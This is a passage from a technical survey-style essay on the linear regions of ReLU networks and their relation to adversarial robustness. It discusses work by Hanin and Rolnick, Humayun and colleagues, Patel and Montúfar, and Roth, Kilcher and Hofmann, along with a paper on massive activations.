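In two dimensions, one can draw the cells. SplineCam, a 2023 tool by Humayun and co-workers, takes a flat patch of the input space, such as one through three training images, and computes from the weights exactly where each neuron's pre-activation is zero on it. It works layer by layer, as in the convexity proof, with each new layer's boundaries cutting the existing polygons into smaller ones along straight lines. The tool can also colour each piece by the size of its slope and overlay the decision boundary. The amount of computation grows with the number of pieces, and a single patch can contain more than 100,000. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) describes such planar regions by their volume, their eccentricity (how elongated they are) and the number of boundaries around them.

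The drawings make cells look larger than they are. A wall that is close to $x$ but nearly parallel to the slice meets it far away, or not at all. On a randomly oriented plane in $n$ dimensions, a wall typically appears about $\sqrt{n/2}$ times further away than it is, which is a factor of 20 for MNIST's 784 pixels and 39 for CIFAR-10. The factor may differ for planes through training images, which are not randomly oriented, but the distance on the slice is never smaller than the true distance.

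| Measure | Cost for one input | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inscribed radius | Gradients of all hidden neurons | Exact distance to the nearest cell boundary | How far the cell extends elsewhere; whether the slope changes much at the boundary |
| Exit distance along $u$ | One forward pass with derivatives, or a binary search | Exact distance to the boundary in that direction | Nearer boundaries in other directions |
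| Shared-activation fraction | Two forward passes | How many neurons differ between two inputs | Where the first one switched |
| Deviation from linearity | Two forward passes and a Jacobian product | Error of the affine prediction for one perturbation | Cell size; a constant slope as opposed to a small one |
| $\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$ | About 50 gradient steps | A large deviation of the loss within the budget | Cell size; the true maximum |
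| Local linearity error | Three forward passes | Bending of the loss between random points near $x$ | Rare directions of strong bending; accuracy of the gradient at $x$ |
| Switches along a path | One forward pass per point | How often neurons switch on the path | Walls off the path; changes in slope |
| Bound $2^C$ in a ball | About $m^2 s$ operations | A ceiling on the number of regions; a certificate if $C = 0$ | The actual number at larger radii |
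| Local complexity (Humayun and colleagues) | $2P$ forward passes | Trends in the density of very close walls | The inscribed radius |
| SplineCam slice | Grows with the number of pieces | Every cell and slope on a flat patch | Close walls nearly parallel to the patch |

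## How large are the cells around data under ordinary training?

To tell whether adversarial training enlarges cells, we need to know how large they are in a network trained on unaltered images. That baseline varies, because cells shrink as the network gets more neurons and their size changes during training. In some networks, the cells around data grow late in ordinary training, and the network becomes harder to attack at about the same time, even without training on adversarial examples.

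### Cells at initialisation and early in training

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, calculated that in a network with $N$ neurons and random weights, the average distance from a point to the nearest cell boundary is at least a constant divided by $N$. Each neuron contributes a roughly fixed area of boundary per unit volume of input space, so the total area per unit volume is proportional to $N$. The points within $\epsilon$ of a boundary therefore take up a share of the space of at most about $2\epsilon$ times that total. When $\epsilon$ is much smaller than $1/N$, this share is small, so most points lie further than $\epsilon$ from every boundary.

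The theorem gives only this lower bound. The average distance would be greater if walls bunched together and left large gaps. The theorem also applies to points drawn uniformly from a region, not to images. Experiments show that real distances also have an upper bound that scales as $1/N$.

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST for up to 20 epochs, reaching test accuracies of 95–98%. They measured the distance to the nearest wall (the inscribed $\ell_2$ radius) at 10,000 random points whose pixels had the same means and variances as MNIST. This distance stayed between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$ throughout training, which is 0.002 to 0.008 for a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons ($N = 192$). Training and test images gave similar results.

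A rough calculation gives a similar value at initialisation. With pixels between 0 and 1, an MNIST image has an $\ell_2$ length of about 9. The initial biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so the first-layer walls almost pass through the all-black image. In 784 dimensions, a randomly oriented wall through that point is typically about $9/\sqrt{784} \approx 0.32$ away from a digit. The nearest of $N$ such walls is about $0.4/N$ away on average.

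Cells of this size are tiny compared with the perturbations that attackers use. Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.03 is a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.84, at least a hundred times the radius in the 192-neuron network. Such a perturbation may stay in the cell if it runs parallel to the nearby walls, but this isn't guaranteed because it extends beyond the inscribed ball.

During training, the average distance to the nearest wall first rose quickly, then fell more slowly. Hanin and Rolnick speculate that a network first learns general patterns, which need few cells, and then memorises individual images, which needs many. For a small network with layers of 16 neurons, the distribution of distances hardly changed over 20 epochs. The distances covered many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to the distance for any particular image.

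They also counted linear regions along straight lines through the zero input and a training image. There was about one region per neuron at initialisation, and the number stayed close to that during training. But these lines are a poor guide to the neighbourhood of the images, because the biases are so small that the lines cross most of the first-layer walls very close to the zero input.

### Near the data and away from it

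Novak and colleagues found fewer walls around real images than elsewhere. They took a network that classified every MNIST training image correctly and counted neuron switches along ellipses in the input space. Switches became much rarer near each image on an ellipse through three training images, while their density was uniform on ellipses through random locations. Paths between images of the same digit also crossed fewer walls than paths between images of different digits.

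The slope followed the same pattern, but this is weaker evidence because Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, not the logits. If a network assigns a probability of 0.999 to one of two classes, the softmax multiplies the slope of the difference between the logits by about 0.001. The probabilities can therefore be almost flat around a training image just because the network is confident there. The switch counts don't have this problem because they depend only on the hidden neurons.

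These counts are more useful for comparing places in one network than for comparing networks of different sizes. Across 2,160 networks that fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, the number of switches did not generally track how well a network performed on unseen data, because larger networks have more neurons to switch. But when networks differed in only one setting, those trained on random labels had more switches than those trained on the correct labels, and those trained with data augmentation had fewer than those trained without it.

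Zhu and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained networks with two or three hidden layers to tell the digit 0 from the digit 4, using 1,000 of their shrunken MNIST images. Every two epochs, they computed their upper bound for a ball of radius 0.4 around each image. The average bound fell during the first few epochs and then rose, while the distance to the nearest wall rose and then fell, as in Hanin and Rolnick's experiments. But Zhu and colleagues' abstract states that balls around training images tend to contain more regions than balls around arbitrary points.

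Two features of the comparison may explain this. First, the bound doubles with every neuron that might switch, so a few images can dominate the average. An image with 20 such neurons adds as much to the average as a million images whose balls each lie in a single cell. Second, the random images were mostly brighter than digits, because Zhu and colleagues drew each pixel uniformly, while most of a digit image is black. When biases are small, the distance from an image to the walls grows in proportion to the image's length, so a ball of fixed radius around a bright random image meets fewer walls even before training.

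Hanin and Rolnick found similar distances to the nearest wall at training images and random points, while Novak and colleagues found fewer switches near training images. The same considerations help explain this disagreement. The distance to the nearest wall depends on one neuron, while the number of switches along a curve depends on all of them, so there could be fewer walls around an image without the nearest one being farther away. Training length may also matter, since Novak and colleagues examined a network that had already fitted every training image, while Hanin and Rolnick averaged over networks trained for at most 20 epochs.

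*Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* tracked the number of linear regions over 100 epochs of training, on a plane through three training images from different classes. In classifiers trained with labels, the number rose rapidly, reaching 12,817 on MNIST and 78,178 on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. This does not show that the cells around the images shrank, because the plane also contains the space between the classes, and the new boundaries may have formed there.

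### The late fall in local complexity

Humayun and colleagues trained networks for much longer and found a further stage. Their measure, local complexity, counts the walls very close to an image. It typically fell at first, rose until the network fitted its training data, and then fell again. The first fall and the rise match what Hanin and Rolnick, and Zhu and colleagues, saw in 20 epochs. The second fall came after the network already classified both training and test images well.

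One of their networks was a ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with skip connections, which they trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation. Another was a 4-layer fully connected network with 200 neurons per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images. During training they repeatedly attacked the test images with PGD, using $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.03 to 0.20, but they never trained the networks on the attacked images.

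In both networks, accuracy under attack began to rise after about $10^4$ training steps. The ResNet18 classified attacked images almost as well as clean ones after $2 \times 10^5$ steps. In the MNIST network, which was trained for $10^5$ steps, the late fall in local complexity also began after about $10^4$. Humayun and colleagues call the late rise in accuracy under attack "delayed robustness", by analogy with "grokking", in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

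The MNIST network was trained on 200 images per step, so $10^4$ steps amount to 2,000 passes through its small training set. Twenty passes through all 60,000 MNIST images would take about 9,400 steps at a common batch size of 128, which is close to where the late fall begins here. Hanin and Rolnick may therefore have stopped too early to see it, although the timing also depends on the architecture and the dataset. In Humayun and colleagues' experiments, the late fall came sooner in wider and deeper networks, and in networks with more training data. Random labels delayed it, which fits the idea that memorising images requires more walls near them.

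In exact two-dimensional slices, Humayun and colleagues saw that the walls leaving the neighbourhood of the images gather around the decision boundary. For one MNIST network after 95,381 steps, they counted the regions in four squares of equal area. The two near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, and the two away from it contained 33,273 and 32,018. This movement explains how the number of regions on a slice can rise while walls move away from the images, because the slice usually includes parts of the decision boundary.

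The slope changes along with the cells. In the slices, it is largest near the decision boundary, where the output switches between classes. A network that is steep there and flat around the data can resist small attacks because of that flatness, whatever the size of its cells, so the timing doesn't establish that cell growth causes the robustness. Humayun and colleagues make a causal claim, but they acknowledge that they have no theory of why the cell walls first gather around the training images and only later move away.

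### Stronger attacks

A network can withstand PGD without being robust. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it fails to find a nearby successful perturbation if the loss around an image is so close to zero that rounding erases the gradient. This problem, called gradient masking, is a particular concern here because the networks become flat and confident around their data.

On CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues used ten PGD steps of size 0.0156, which can change a pixel's value by at most 0.156 in total. If the attack started from the original image, it could not have used the full budget of 0.16 or 0.20. On MNIST they used 100 steps, so this limitation doesn't apply.

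AutoAttack is a standard test for gradient masking. It combines two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, an attack that minimises the size of the perturbation, and a random search that needs no gradients. Humayun and colleagues report that accuracy under AutoAttack also rises during delayed generalisation. This is evidence that robustness increases, but it doesn't show how much of the robustness measured with PGD is real.

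*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* checks this more widely, using AutoAttack instead of PGD throughout. Accuracy under attack again rose as local complexity fell in a ResNet18, a fully connected network with skip connections, and several transformers. The gain is therefore not just an artefact of weak PGD attacks.

But the budgets in these tests were very small. For the ResNet18 and the vision transformers, the budget was 0.0025, which is less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image ($1/255 \approx 0.0039$). The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is $8/255$, or about 0.031, which is more than twelve times as large. The budget for the MNIST network was 0.03. So ordinary training can produce some genuine robustness, but the AutoAttack results for colour images used budgets far below those researchers usually use to test adversarially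 trained networks.

### Batch normalisation

Humayun and colleagues left batch normalisation out of their main experiments because of its effect on local complexity. When they added it after every convolution in a CIFAR-10 network, local complexity was higher overall and no longer fell early in training. It still fell somewhat late in training, but more cell walls remained near the data, and robustness against PGD either did not appear or came much later. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation on the full ImageNet dataset, local complexity kept rising.

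The likely reason is that batch normalisation moves the walls towards the data. Suppose a neuron has values 3, 4 and 5 on three images before normalisation. All are positive, so none of the images is at the neuron's wall. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean, changing the values to $-1$, 0 and 1, so the wall now runs through the middle of the data.

More generally, let $v$ be the vector that enters a layer and $w$ a neuron's weights. Subtracting a number $\mu$ from $w \cdot v$ puts the neuron's wall where $w \cdot v = \mu$. The mean squared distance from a batch of vectors to this wall is

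$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(w \cdot v_i - \mu)^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

This is smallest when $\mu$ is the mean of the $w \cdot v_i$, which is the number that batch normalisation subtracts. Batch normalisation therefore places a wall of given orientation as close to the data as possible in the mean-square sense. Balestriero and Baraniuk proved this in 2022, and Humayun and colleagues use it to explain their experiments.

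The result explains why batch normalisation tends to keep walls near the data, but it doesn't imply that every network with batch normalisation has small cells. After rescaling the values, batch normalisation also adds a learned shift $\beta$, and a large shift can move the wall away from the data again. The distances are also measured in the space of the layer's inputs, not in the space of images.

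Layer normalisation, which transformers use, computes the mean and spread over the entries of a single vector, so it does not centre each neuron's wall on the dataset. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* kept layer normalisation in its transformers and still observed delayed robustness.

The baseline therefore depends on the architecture. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, and there is little reason to expect longer ordinary training to move the cell boundaries away from the data in these networks. A comparison between ordinary and adversarial training is fair only if both networks use the same normalisation and train for long enough.

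### Do fewer walls imply a smaller slope?

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, sought a theoretical explanation for these observations. Their local complexity differs from Humayun and colleagues'. They add a small random number to every bias, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and compute the expected area of wall per unit of volume at a point. They then average over the data. For a ReLU network, the result is approximately

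$$\mathrm{LC} \approx \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\, \|\nabla z_j(x)\|_2 \; \rho_\sigma(z_j(x)) \,\big],$$

where $z_j$ is the pre-activation of neuron $j$ and $\rho_\sigma$ is the density of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The sum includes a neuron only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output, since otherwise its wall has no effect on the function there.

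In the two-neuron example at $x = (1, 0.4)$, the pre-activations are 0.4 and 0.6 and both gradients have length $\sqrt2$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the neurons contribute 0.82 and 0.55, so the local complexity at $x$ is 1.37. With $\sigma = 0.1$, it is only 0.002, because noise of that size almost never moves either wall as far as $x$. Thus $\sigma$ sets how close a wall must be to $x$ to contribute noticeably to the local complexity.

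Local complexity also depends on the scale of the weights, as do distances measured at a layer's input. Making the first layer's weights and biases ten times larger and the output weights ten times smaller changes no cell, but at $\sigma = 0.5$ it reduces the local complexity from 1.37 to practically zero, because the noise is now small compared with the pre-activations. A fall in this measure during training can therefore reflect growing weights as well as cell walls moving away from the data.

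Patel and Montúfar's main result for robustness connects local complexity to the total variation, which they define as the average length of the network's gradient over the data. Any change in the output has to pass through every layer. The output's gradient can't be longer than the sum of the lengths of one layer's neuron gradients, multiplied by the most that the remaining layers can magnify a change. Call that magnification $C_\ell$ for layer $\ell$. The neuron gradients also appear in the local complexity, which leads to a bound of the form

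$$\mathrm{TV} \le \frac{\max_\ell C_\ell}{L\,c}\,\big(\mathrm{LC} + \text{corrections}\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers and $c$ depends on the noise. The corrections account for neurons whose pre-activations are far from zero and for neurons with no active path to the output. If the magnification stays bounded and the corrections are small, a network with low local complexity has a small average slope.

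Larger output weights make the function steeper without moving any wall or changing the local complexity, so no bound on the slope could rely on the positions of the walls alone. This bound remains valid only because the magnification $C_\ell$ grows with the output weights. Patel and Montúfar acknowledge that the relationship can become more complicated during training, because the magnification changes too.

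A small average slope doesn't guarantee robustness. Patel and Montúfar prove that, for a network with a single input number, a small enough total variation rules out adversarial examples near a point that the network classifies with a clear margin. The output must slope somewhere between that point and an adversarial example to change sign, and this slope raises the average over the data. With thousands of pixels, a steep direction may pass through a region so small that it hardly affects the average. Patel and Montúfar also argue, more informally, that small gradients make it harder for PGD to find adversarial examples. But gradient masking works the same way, so the argument supports robustness against PGD more than robustness in general.

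They also connect local complexity to the number of directions in which a layer's features can vary. The local rank of a layer is the average rank of its Jacobian over the data. If it is three, small changes to an image can move the layer's pre-activations in only three independent directions on average. The combined size of a layer's neuron gradients is at most the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches a vector, times the square root of the Jacobian's rank. So if the gradients stay bounded, a network with low-dimensional features must have low local complexity.

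Experiments support the connection in simple cases. In a 4-layer network trained to map one set of normally distributed vectors to another, the local rank and local complexity both dropped suddenly late in training. On other datasets the rank behaved less simply. Patel and Montúfar also repeated the MNIST experiment with 1,000 images and a 4-layer, 200-wide network, starting from weights twice the usual size. Local complexity and total variation fell late in training while robustness rose, so the late fall is not specific to Humayun and colleagues' way of counting walls. But because the slope fell at the same time, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of larger cells on robustness from that of a smaller slope.

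Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, might be one cause of the late fall, but it can't be necessary for it. Patel and Montúfar bound the local complexity by a power of the size of the weights and find that stronger weight decay usually lowers this complexity, so weight decay may reduce the overall density of walls. But Humayun and colleagues found that stronger weight decay delayed the late fall in their MNIST networks, and their ResNet18 showed delayed robustness with no weight decay at all.

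### Very large activations

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* proposes that massive activations cause the walls to move. These are the few entries of the hidden vectors that, in many trained networks, become orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Skip connections carry them from layer to layer, and the paper argues that they push the hidden vectors away from the walls.

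Let $h$ be the vector that enters a layer, with one very large entry $h_k$, and let the remaining entries have a combined length of less than $\eta |h_k|$ for some $\eta$ below 1. For a neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, write $w_{-k}$ for its weights on the other entries. The distance from $h$ to the neuron's wall is then at least

$$\frac{|h_k|\,\big(|w_k| - \eta\,\|w_{-k}\|\big) - |b|}{\|w\|}.$$

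If the bracket is positive, this distance grows in proportion to the large entry. Suppose $h_k = 100$ and the vector of other entries has norm 3. If a neuron has a weight of 0.2 on the large entry, a vector of other weights with norm 1 and no bias, the large entry contributes 20 to its pre-activation and the others contribute between $-3$ and 3 in total. The pre-activation is therefore at least 17, far from the switching point at zero. Without the large entry, it would lie between $-3$ and 3, and a small change could switch the neuron.

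The paper extends this argument through a whole network with skip connections. A ball of radius $\delta$ around the starting vector can grow by a factor of $1 + \alpha$ in each layer, where $\alpha$ is the largest stretch of any weight matrix. The large entry must be big enough to keep the enlarged ball away from every wall, so its required size grows exponentially with depth. With $\alpha = 1$, the ball can be 2,048 times as large when it reaches the twelfth layer. Every neuron must also give the large entry enough weight. The theorem shows that massive activations can enlarge cells, but it doesn't show that the massive activations in trained networks meet its conditions.

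The theorem also does not cover attention or layer normalisation, so its proof does not apply to transformers. Layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters the next block, so a larger entry cannot increase the distance to the walls without limit. A larger entry does shrink perturbations of the other entries, because layer normalisation divides them by the vector's standard deviation, which the larger entry increases. The intuition behind the theorem may therefore still carry over to transformers.

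The paper tested causation by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained transformers: a small vision transformer (ViT Tiny), a GPT model trained on Shakespeare, and the language model Pythia 160M. As a control, it zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. The attack measure is the share of predictions, initially correct or not, that stay the same under AutoAttack.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy (%) | Predictions unchanged under attack (%) | Local complexity |
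|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88 | 39.84 | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Largest 4 | 59.38 | 21.88 | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72 | 38.75 | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48 | 59.38 | 11.65 |
| GPT | Largest 4 | 25.98 | 1.95 | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67 | 57.30 | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21 | 6.64 | 2,483.28 |
| Pythia 160M | Largest 6 | 21.09 | 0.98 | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55 | 6.05 | 2,517.70 |

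Zeroing four massive activations in the GPT model almost quadrupled its local complexity, and nearly all of its predictions then changed under attack. Zeroing four random activations had almost no effect. In a fully connected network with skip connections, zeroing the dominant activation before the last layer also raised the number of regions on a slice from 3,083 to 4,558. These results are good evidence that massive activations help keep hidden vectors away from the places where neurons switch.

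It is weaker evidence that the extra walls caused the loss of robustness, because the GPT model's accuracy also fell from 63.48% to 25.98%. A model that damaged probably makes its remaining predictions by smaller margins, so an attack can overturn them more easily even if no wall has moved. Counting unchanged predictions instead of correct ones doesn't solve this problem, and neither does the random control, which left accuracy almost intact. A better control would disturb other activations until accuracy fell by the same amount. The ViT Tiny result is somewhat more convincing, because its accuracy fell by only 12.5 percentage points while the share of unchanged predictions fell by almost half.

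The late fall does not require massive activations that persist through the network. Humayun and colleagues observed it in a plain fully connected MNIST network, which has no skip connections to carry large values forward. In the massive-activations paper's MNIST network, large values still appeared in the first layer after the skip connections were removed, but they faded in later layers.

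## What does adversarial training do to the cells?

In *Adversarial Training Generalizes Data-dependent Spectral Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) trained the same network by ordinary training, by adversarial training and with two penalties on its slope, then measured how linear each version was around test images. A later version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS 2020 as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. The results are good evidence that adversarial training moves cell boundaries away from the data. But they did not measure cell size, and the adversarially trained network's cells are probably still far smaller than the perturbations it withstands.

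### Four ways to train one network

The main network classifies CIFAR-10 images and has seven convolutional layers with ReLUs, batch normalisation and max-pooling. Its standard version is trained to minimise the softmax loss.

To train the adversarial network, Roth and colleagues ran ten PGD steps of length 0.35 on each training image, within an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.75. They chose the smallest budget at which the attack fooled the standard network on almost every image. They say their conclusions also held with more attack steps. Training on single-step attacks, however, can produce strongly nonlinear networks.

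The third version uses data-dependent spectral-norm regularisation. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. At each training image $x$, the method finds the input direction $v$ that the Jacobian stretches most, by multiplying a vector back and forth through the network ten times. It then adds this penalty to the loss:

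$$\lambda\, \| f(x + \varepsilon v) - f(x) \|_2^2 .$$

If $x + \varepsilon v$ stays in the cell of $x$, the penalty equals $\lambda \varepsilon^2$ times the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value. But $\varepsilon$ is again 1.75, so $x + \varepsilon v$ may lie beyond many cell boundaries, and the penalty then depends on the network's output there. The penalty's effect on linearity is therefore weak evidence about what a penalty on the slope at $x$ alone would do. Roth and colleagues preferred this form to a penalty on the Jacobian itself because it was numerically more stable.

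The fourth version penalises the largest singular value of every weight matrix, without using any data. The product of these values is an upper limit on the network's slope everywhere in the input space, including where there are no images. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change sharply between classes, so this limit would have to be large even though the classifier is flat around every image. Roth and colleagues therefore expected this global penalty to act mostly on the empty parts of the input space, and the data-dependent penalty to act around the data.

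They set the strength of each penalty so that the network lost about as much accuracy on clean images as the adversarially trained one.

| Network | Training method | Accuracy on clean test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7-layer CNN | Standard | 93.5 |
| 7-layer CNN | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 1.75 | 83.6 |
| 7-layer CNN | Data-dependent spectral norm | 84.6 |
| 7-layer CNN | Global spectral norm | 81.5 |
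| 7-layer CNN | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 82.9 |
| 7-layer CNN | Data-dependent operator norm, for $\ell_\infty$ | 83.0 |
| Wide residual network | Standard | 96.3 |
| Wide residual network | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ budget 1.75 | 91.8 |
| Wide residual network | Data-dependent spectral norm | 91.3 |

The wide residual network, a larger model with 28 layers, was used only to test accuracy under attack. All linearity measurements come from the 7-layer network.

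Adversarial training might make a network more linear just by making it less accurate, since a network that fits its data less closely might need fewer boundaries near the images. The network with the global penalty is a useful control for this. It lost the most accuracy, so if this explanation is right, it should be at least as linear as the adversarially trained network.

Training length is less well controlled. Roth and colleagues started the regularised networks from one that was already trained, and tuned the number of further epochs. A standard network trained for the same extra time would have been a cleaner baseline. The extra training probably matters little, because all versions use batch normalisation, which tends to keep boundaries near the data however long ordinary training lasts.

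### The units of the attack budget

The budget of 1.75 is hard to compare with distances in other papers because its units are unclear. Roth and colleagues standardise each image to zero mean and unit variance "when passing it to the classifier", and the attack could act on the image before or after this step.

If the perturbation is applied to pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of length 1.75 can change each of the 3,072 values by about 0.032, or 8 brightness levels out of 255. The $\ell_\infty$ budget in the table is also 8/255, and its plots use 8-bit brightness levels, which suggests ordinary pixel units.

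If the attack instead acts on the standardised image, converting the perturbation to ordinary pixel units means multiplying it by the standard deviation of the image's pixels. With a typical standard deviation of about 0.25, a budget of 1.75 becomes 0.44. The accuracies fit this reading better. PGD usually defeats ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers at $\ell_2$ budgets well below 1.75 in pixel units, yet 1.75 was the smallest budget that worked on almost every image. An accuracy of 91.8% on clean images would also be surprisingly high for a network trained against an attack with a budget of 1.75 in pixel units.

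The comparison between training methods holds in either case because they all use the same scale. Only a comparison with a radius from another source could be wrong by a factor of about four.

### How steep the networks are around an image

Roth and colleagues computed all the singular values of the Jacobian at 200 test images and at attacked copies of them. Each Jacobian has at most ten nonzero singular values because the network has ten logits. Computing the Jacobian one input axis at a time was numerically unstable, so they froze every ReLU in its state at the image, ran many randomly perturbed copies of the image through the frozen network, and fitted a linear regression to the outputs. The frozen network is exactly affine, so the regression recovers its matrix.

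Adversarial training reduced the singular values substantially, and the data-dependent penalty reduced them slightly more. The global penalty had almost no effect, even with ten rounds of its singular-value computation per training step instead of one.

They then tracked the largest singular value while moving away from each image in random and adversarial directions. Near the images, it was large in the standard network but stayed low in the adversarially trained network and the one with the data-dependent penalty.

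These measurements of slope give little information about where the cell boundaries lie. If the largest singular value changes, the input has left its cell, because the Jacobian is constant inside each cell. In the two-neuron example, the value falls from 3.16 to 2.83 when the first neuron switches off and the second stays on. But a value that stays low doesn't prove that the input has stayed in one cell, because the input could pass through thousands of cells whose slopes are all small.

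The small slope is associated with robustness. On 2,000 attacked test images, the network with the data-dependent penalty was about as accurate as the adversarially trained one over a range of attack strengths, while the global penalty gave almost no protection. Roth and colleagues got a similar result on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives and found they could trade one off against the other continuously. All these accuracies were measured under PGD, so a stronger attack could lower them.

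The direction of the attack's perturbation gives some indication of how far the linear approximation holds. For every training method, the perturbation pointed largely in the direction that the Jacobian at $x$ stretches most, while a network with random weights showed no such alignment. The alignment weakened as the perturbation grew, which Roth and colleagues attribute to the network deviating more from linearity. The alignment was stronger in the adversarially trained network and the one with the data-dependent penalty than in the other two trained networks.

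So the slope at the image remains a better guide to the attack in these two networks. This is only indirect evidence of linearity, because the softmax loss weights the logits differently as their values change, and the best attack direction can therefore change even inside a single cell.

### How far the linear approximation holds

The more direct test is the deviation from linearity, which Roth and colleagues measured along random and adversarial directions from 200 test images.

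Both adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty made the network considerably more linear in random and adversarial directions. In random directions, the deviation from linearity stayed flat even for fairly large perturbations. In adversarial directions, it stayed flat up to about the training budget, then grew roughly in proportion to the distance. The network with the global penalty behaved much like the standard one despite its low accuracy, so a loss of accuracy is not enough to make a network linear. The conclusions were the same for adversarial $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, which none of the four networks had trained on.

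A smaller slope could account for part of this. A network whose outputs change less also has a smaller deviation, and Roth and colleagues did not divide the deviation by the size of the change.

The shape of the curve is more informative than its height, because shrinking the network's outputs lowers the curve without changing the distance at which the deviation starts to grow. Shrinking can, however, make the early growth too small to notice on a plot that also shows the standard network.

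A single boundary produces this shape. In the two-neuron example, the deviation along a path from $(1, 0.4)$ in the direction $(-1, -1)/\sqrt2$ is zero up to a distance of 0.283, where the first neuron switches off, and then grows at a constant rate of $\sqrt2$.

The deviation stays flat and then rises in a straight line, which suggests that the slope hardly changes within the training budget, changes near its edge, and is then fairly steady again. That would make sense, since adversarial training only uses inputs inside the budget. If thousands of boundaries were spread evenly along the path and each changed the slope a little, the deviation would curve upwards from the start, because the error in the slope would keep growing. But the curves are averages over 200 images, which can hide a lot of variation.

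The deviation can be close to zero even if the perturbed image leaves its cell, because the path may cross many boundaries where the slope barely changes, or where the changes cancel. Studying the cells therefore requires checking which neurons are active along the path.

### How many neurons keep their state

Roth and colleagues compared networks using the shared-activation fraction. When they added random noise to test images, more neurons kept their state in the adversarially trained network and in the one with the data-dependent penalty than in the standard network. They found the same with adversarial perturbations and concluded that both methods enlarge the cells around data.

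Shrinking the outputs can lower the deviation, but it can't by itself raise this fraction, because multiplying a neuron's pre-activation by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The result is therefore evidence about the boundaries themselves, and it is consistent with the flat stretch in the deviation curves.

As a control, they replaced the test images with inputs drawn uniformly at random, and the fraction was then the same for every training method. This helps rule out the explanation that adversarial training merely produces more neurons that are off for every input, because those would raise the fraction around random inputs too.

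The control doesn't rule out every version of this explanation. If adversarial training produced more neurons that are off for all photographs and on for random noise, the fraction would rise only around the photographs. One could argue that this really enlarges the cells there, since a neuron with no boundary near any photograph can't limit a cell around one. It would still differ from moving the boundaries of neurons that the network uses.

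The control also doesn't show how far from the data the effect extends. Images with random pixels look like television static, and their fine-grained contrast is nothing like a photograph's. An average of two photographs, or a photograph with a patch covered, would better test what happens between the data points.

A further problem is that the printed formula, taken literally, counts only neurons that are on at both inputs. If Roth and colleagues computed the fraction that way, each network's curve starts at the share of neurons that are on for the unperturbed image. If this share is 30% in one network and 40% in another, the second curve starts higher, and may stay higher, even if the first network has larger cells. Dividing by the number of neurons that are on at $x$ would make both curves start at the same value. So would counting all neurons that keep the same state, whether on or off,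 which is probably what they intended.

The fraction also leaves out the boundaries that max-pooling adds. Adversarial training could in principle make the ReLUs more stable and the pooling units less stable. This is unlikely to matter much, because the deviation curves compare true outputs and so include the effect of the pooling units.

### From a fraction to a cell size

How large might the cells be? A rough calculation connects the fraction under random noise to the distance of the nearest boundary.

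Noise of length 1.75 in a random direction typically moves the image only $1.75/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.032$ perpendicular to a given boundary. It therefore mainly flips neurons whose boundaries are within about 0.03 of the image, so we learn little from the measurement about boundaries further away.

Now suppose that the distances to the boundaries are spread evenly near zero, with an average gap of $s$ between one distance and the next. A neuron at distance $d$ flips if the noise moves the image by more than $d$ towards its boundary. Treating this movement as normally distributed with standard deviation 0.032 and adding up the probabilities, the expected number of flips is

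$$F \approx \frac{0.4 \times 0.032}{s} \approx \frac{0.013}{s}.$$

The nearest boundary lies about $s$ from the image, so the inscribed radius is roughly $0.013/F$.

If 99% of the neurons in a hypothetical 100,000-neuron network keep their state, the other 1,000 flip, and the estimated radius is 0.000013. Hanin and Rolnick's range for ordinary training, $0.4/N$ to $1.5/N$ for $N$ neurons, gives 0.000004 to 0.000015 for a network of this size, although they measured it on much smaller, fully connected networks.

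If adversarial training raised the fraction to 99.75%, only 250 neurons would flip and the cell's radius would be four times as large, about 0.00005. The budget of 1.75 would still be more than 30,000 times larger.

The percentages here are invented, and the assumption of evenly spread distances could fail. Adversarial training might mainly move the closest boundaries away, and the radius would then grow by more than we would estimate from the number of flips. Or it might move most boundaries away but leave a few very close, so that the fraction rose while the radius hardly grew. Still, the calculation shows that cells can be tiny even when the fraction is 99.9%. For the nearest boundary to be as far away as 0.013, random noise of length 1.75 would have to flip only about one neuron in the whole network.

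### Does the attack stay inside the cell?

This question matters because the theorem in the same paper, which equates a form of adversarial training with data-dependent regularisation, assumes that the entire ball of permitted perturbations lies in one cell. A conference reviewer of Roth and colleagues' paper doubted that this holds for realistic budgets such as 8/255. A second reviewer objected that it would have to hold throughout training, and asked for plots of the activation patterns during training.

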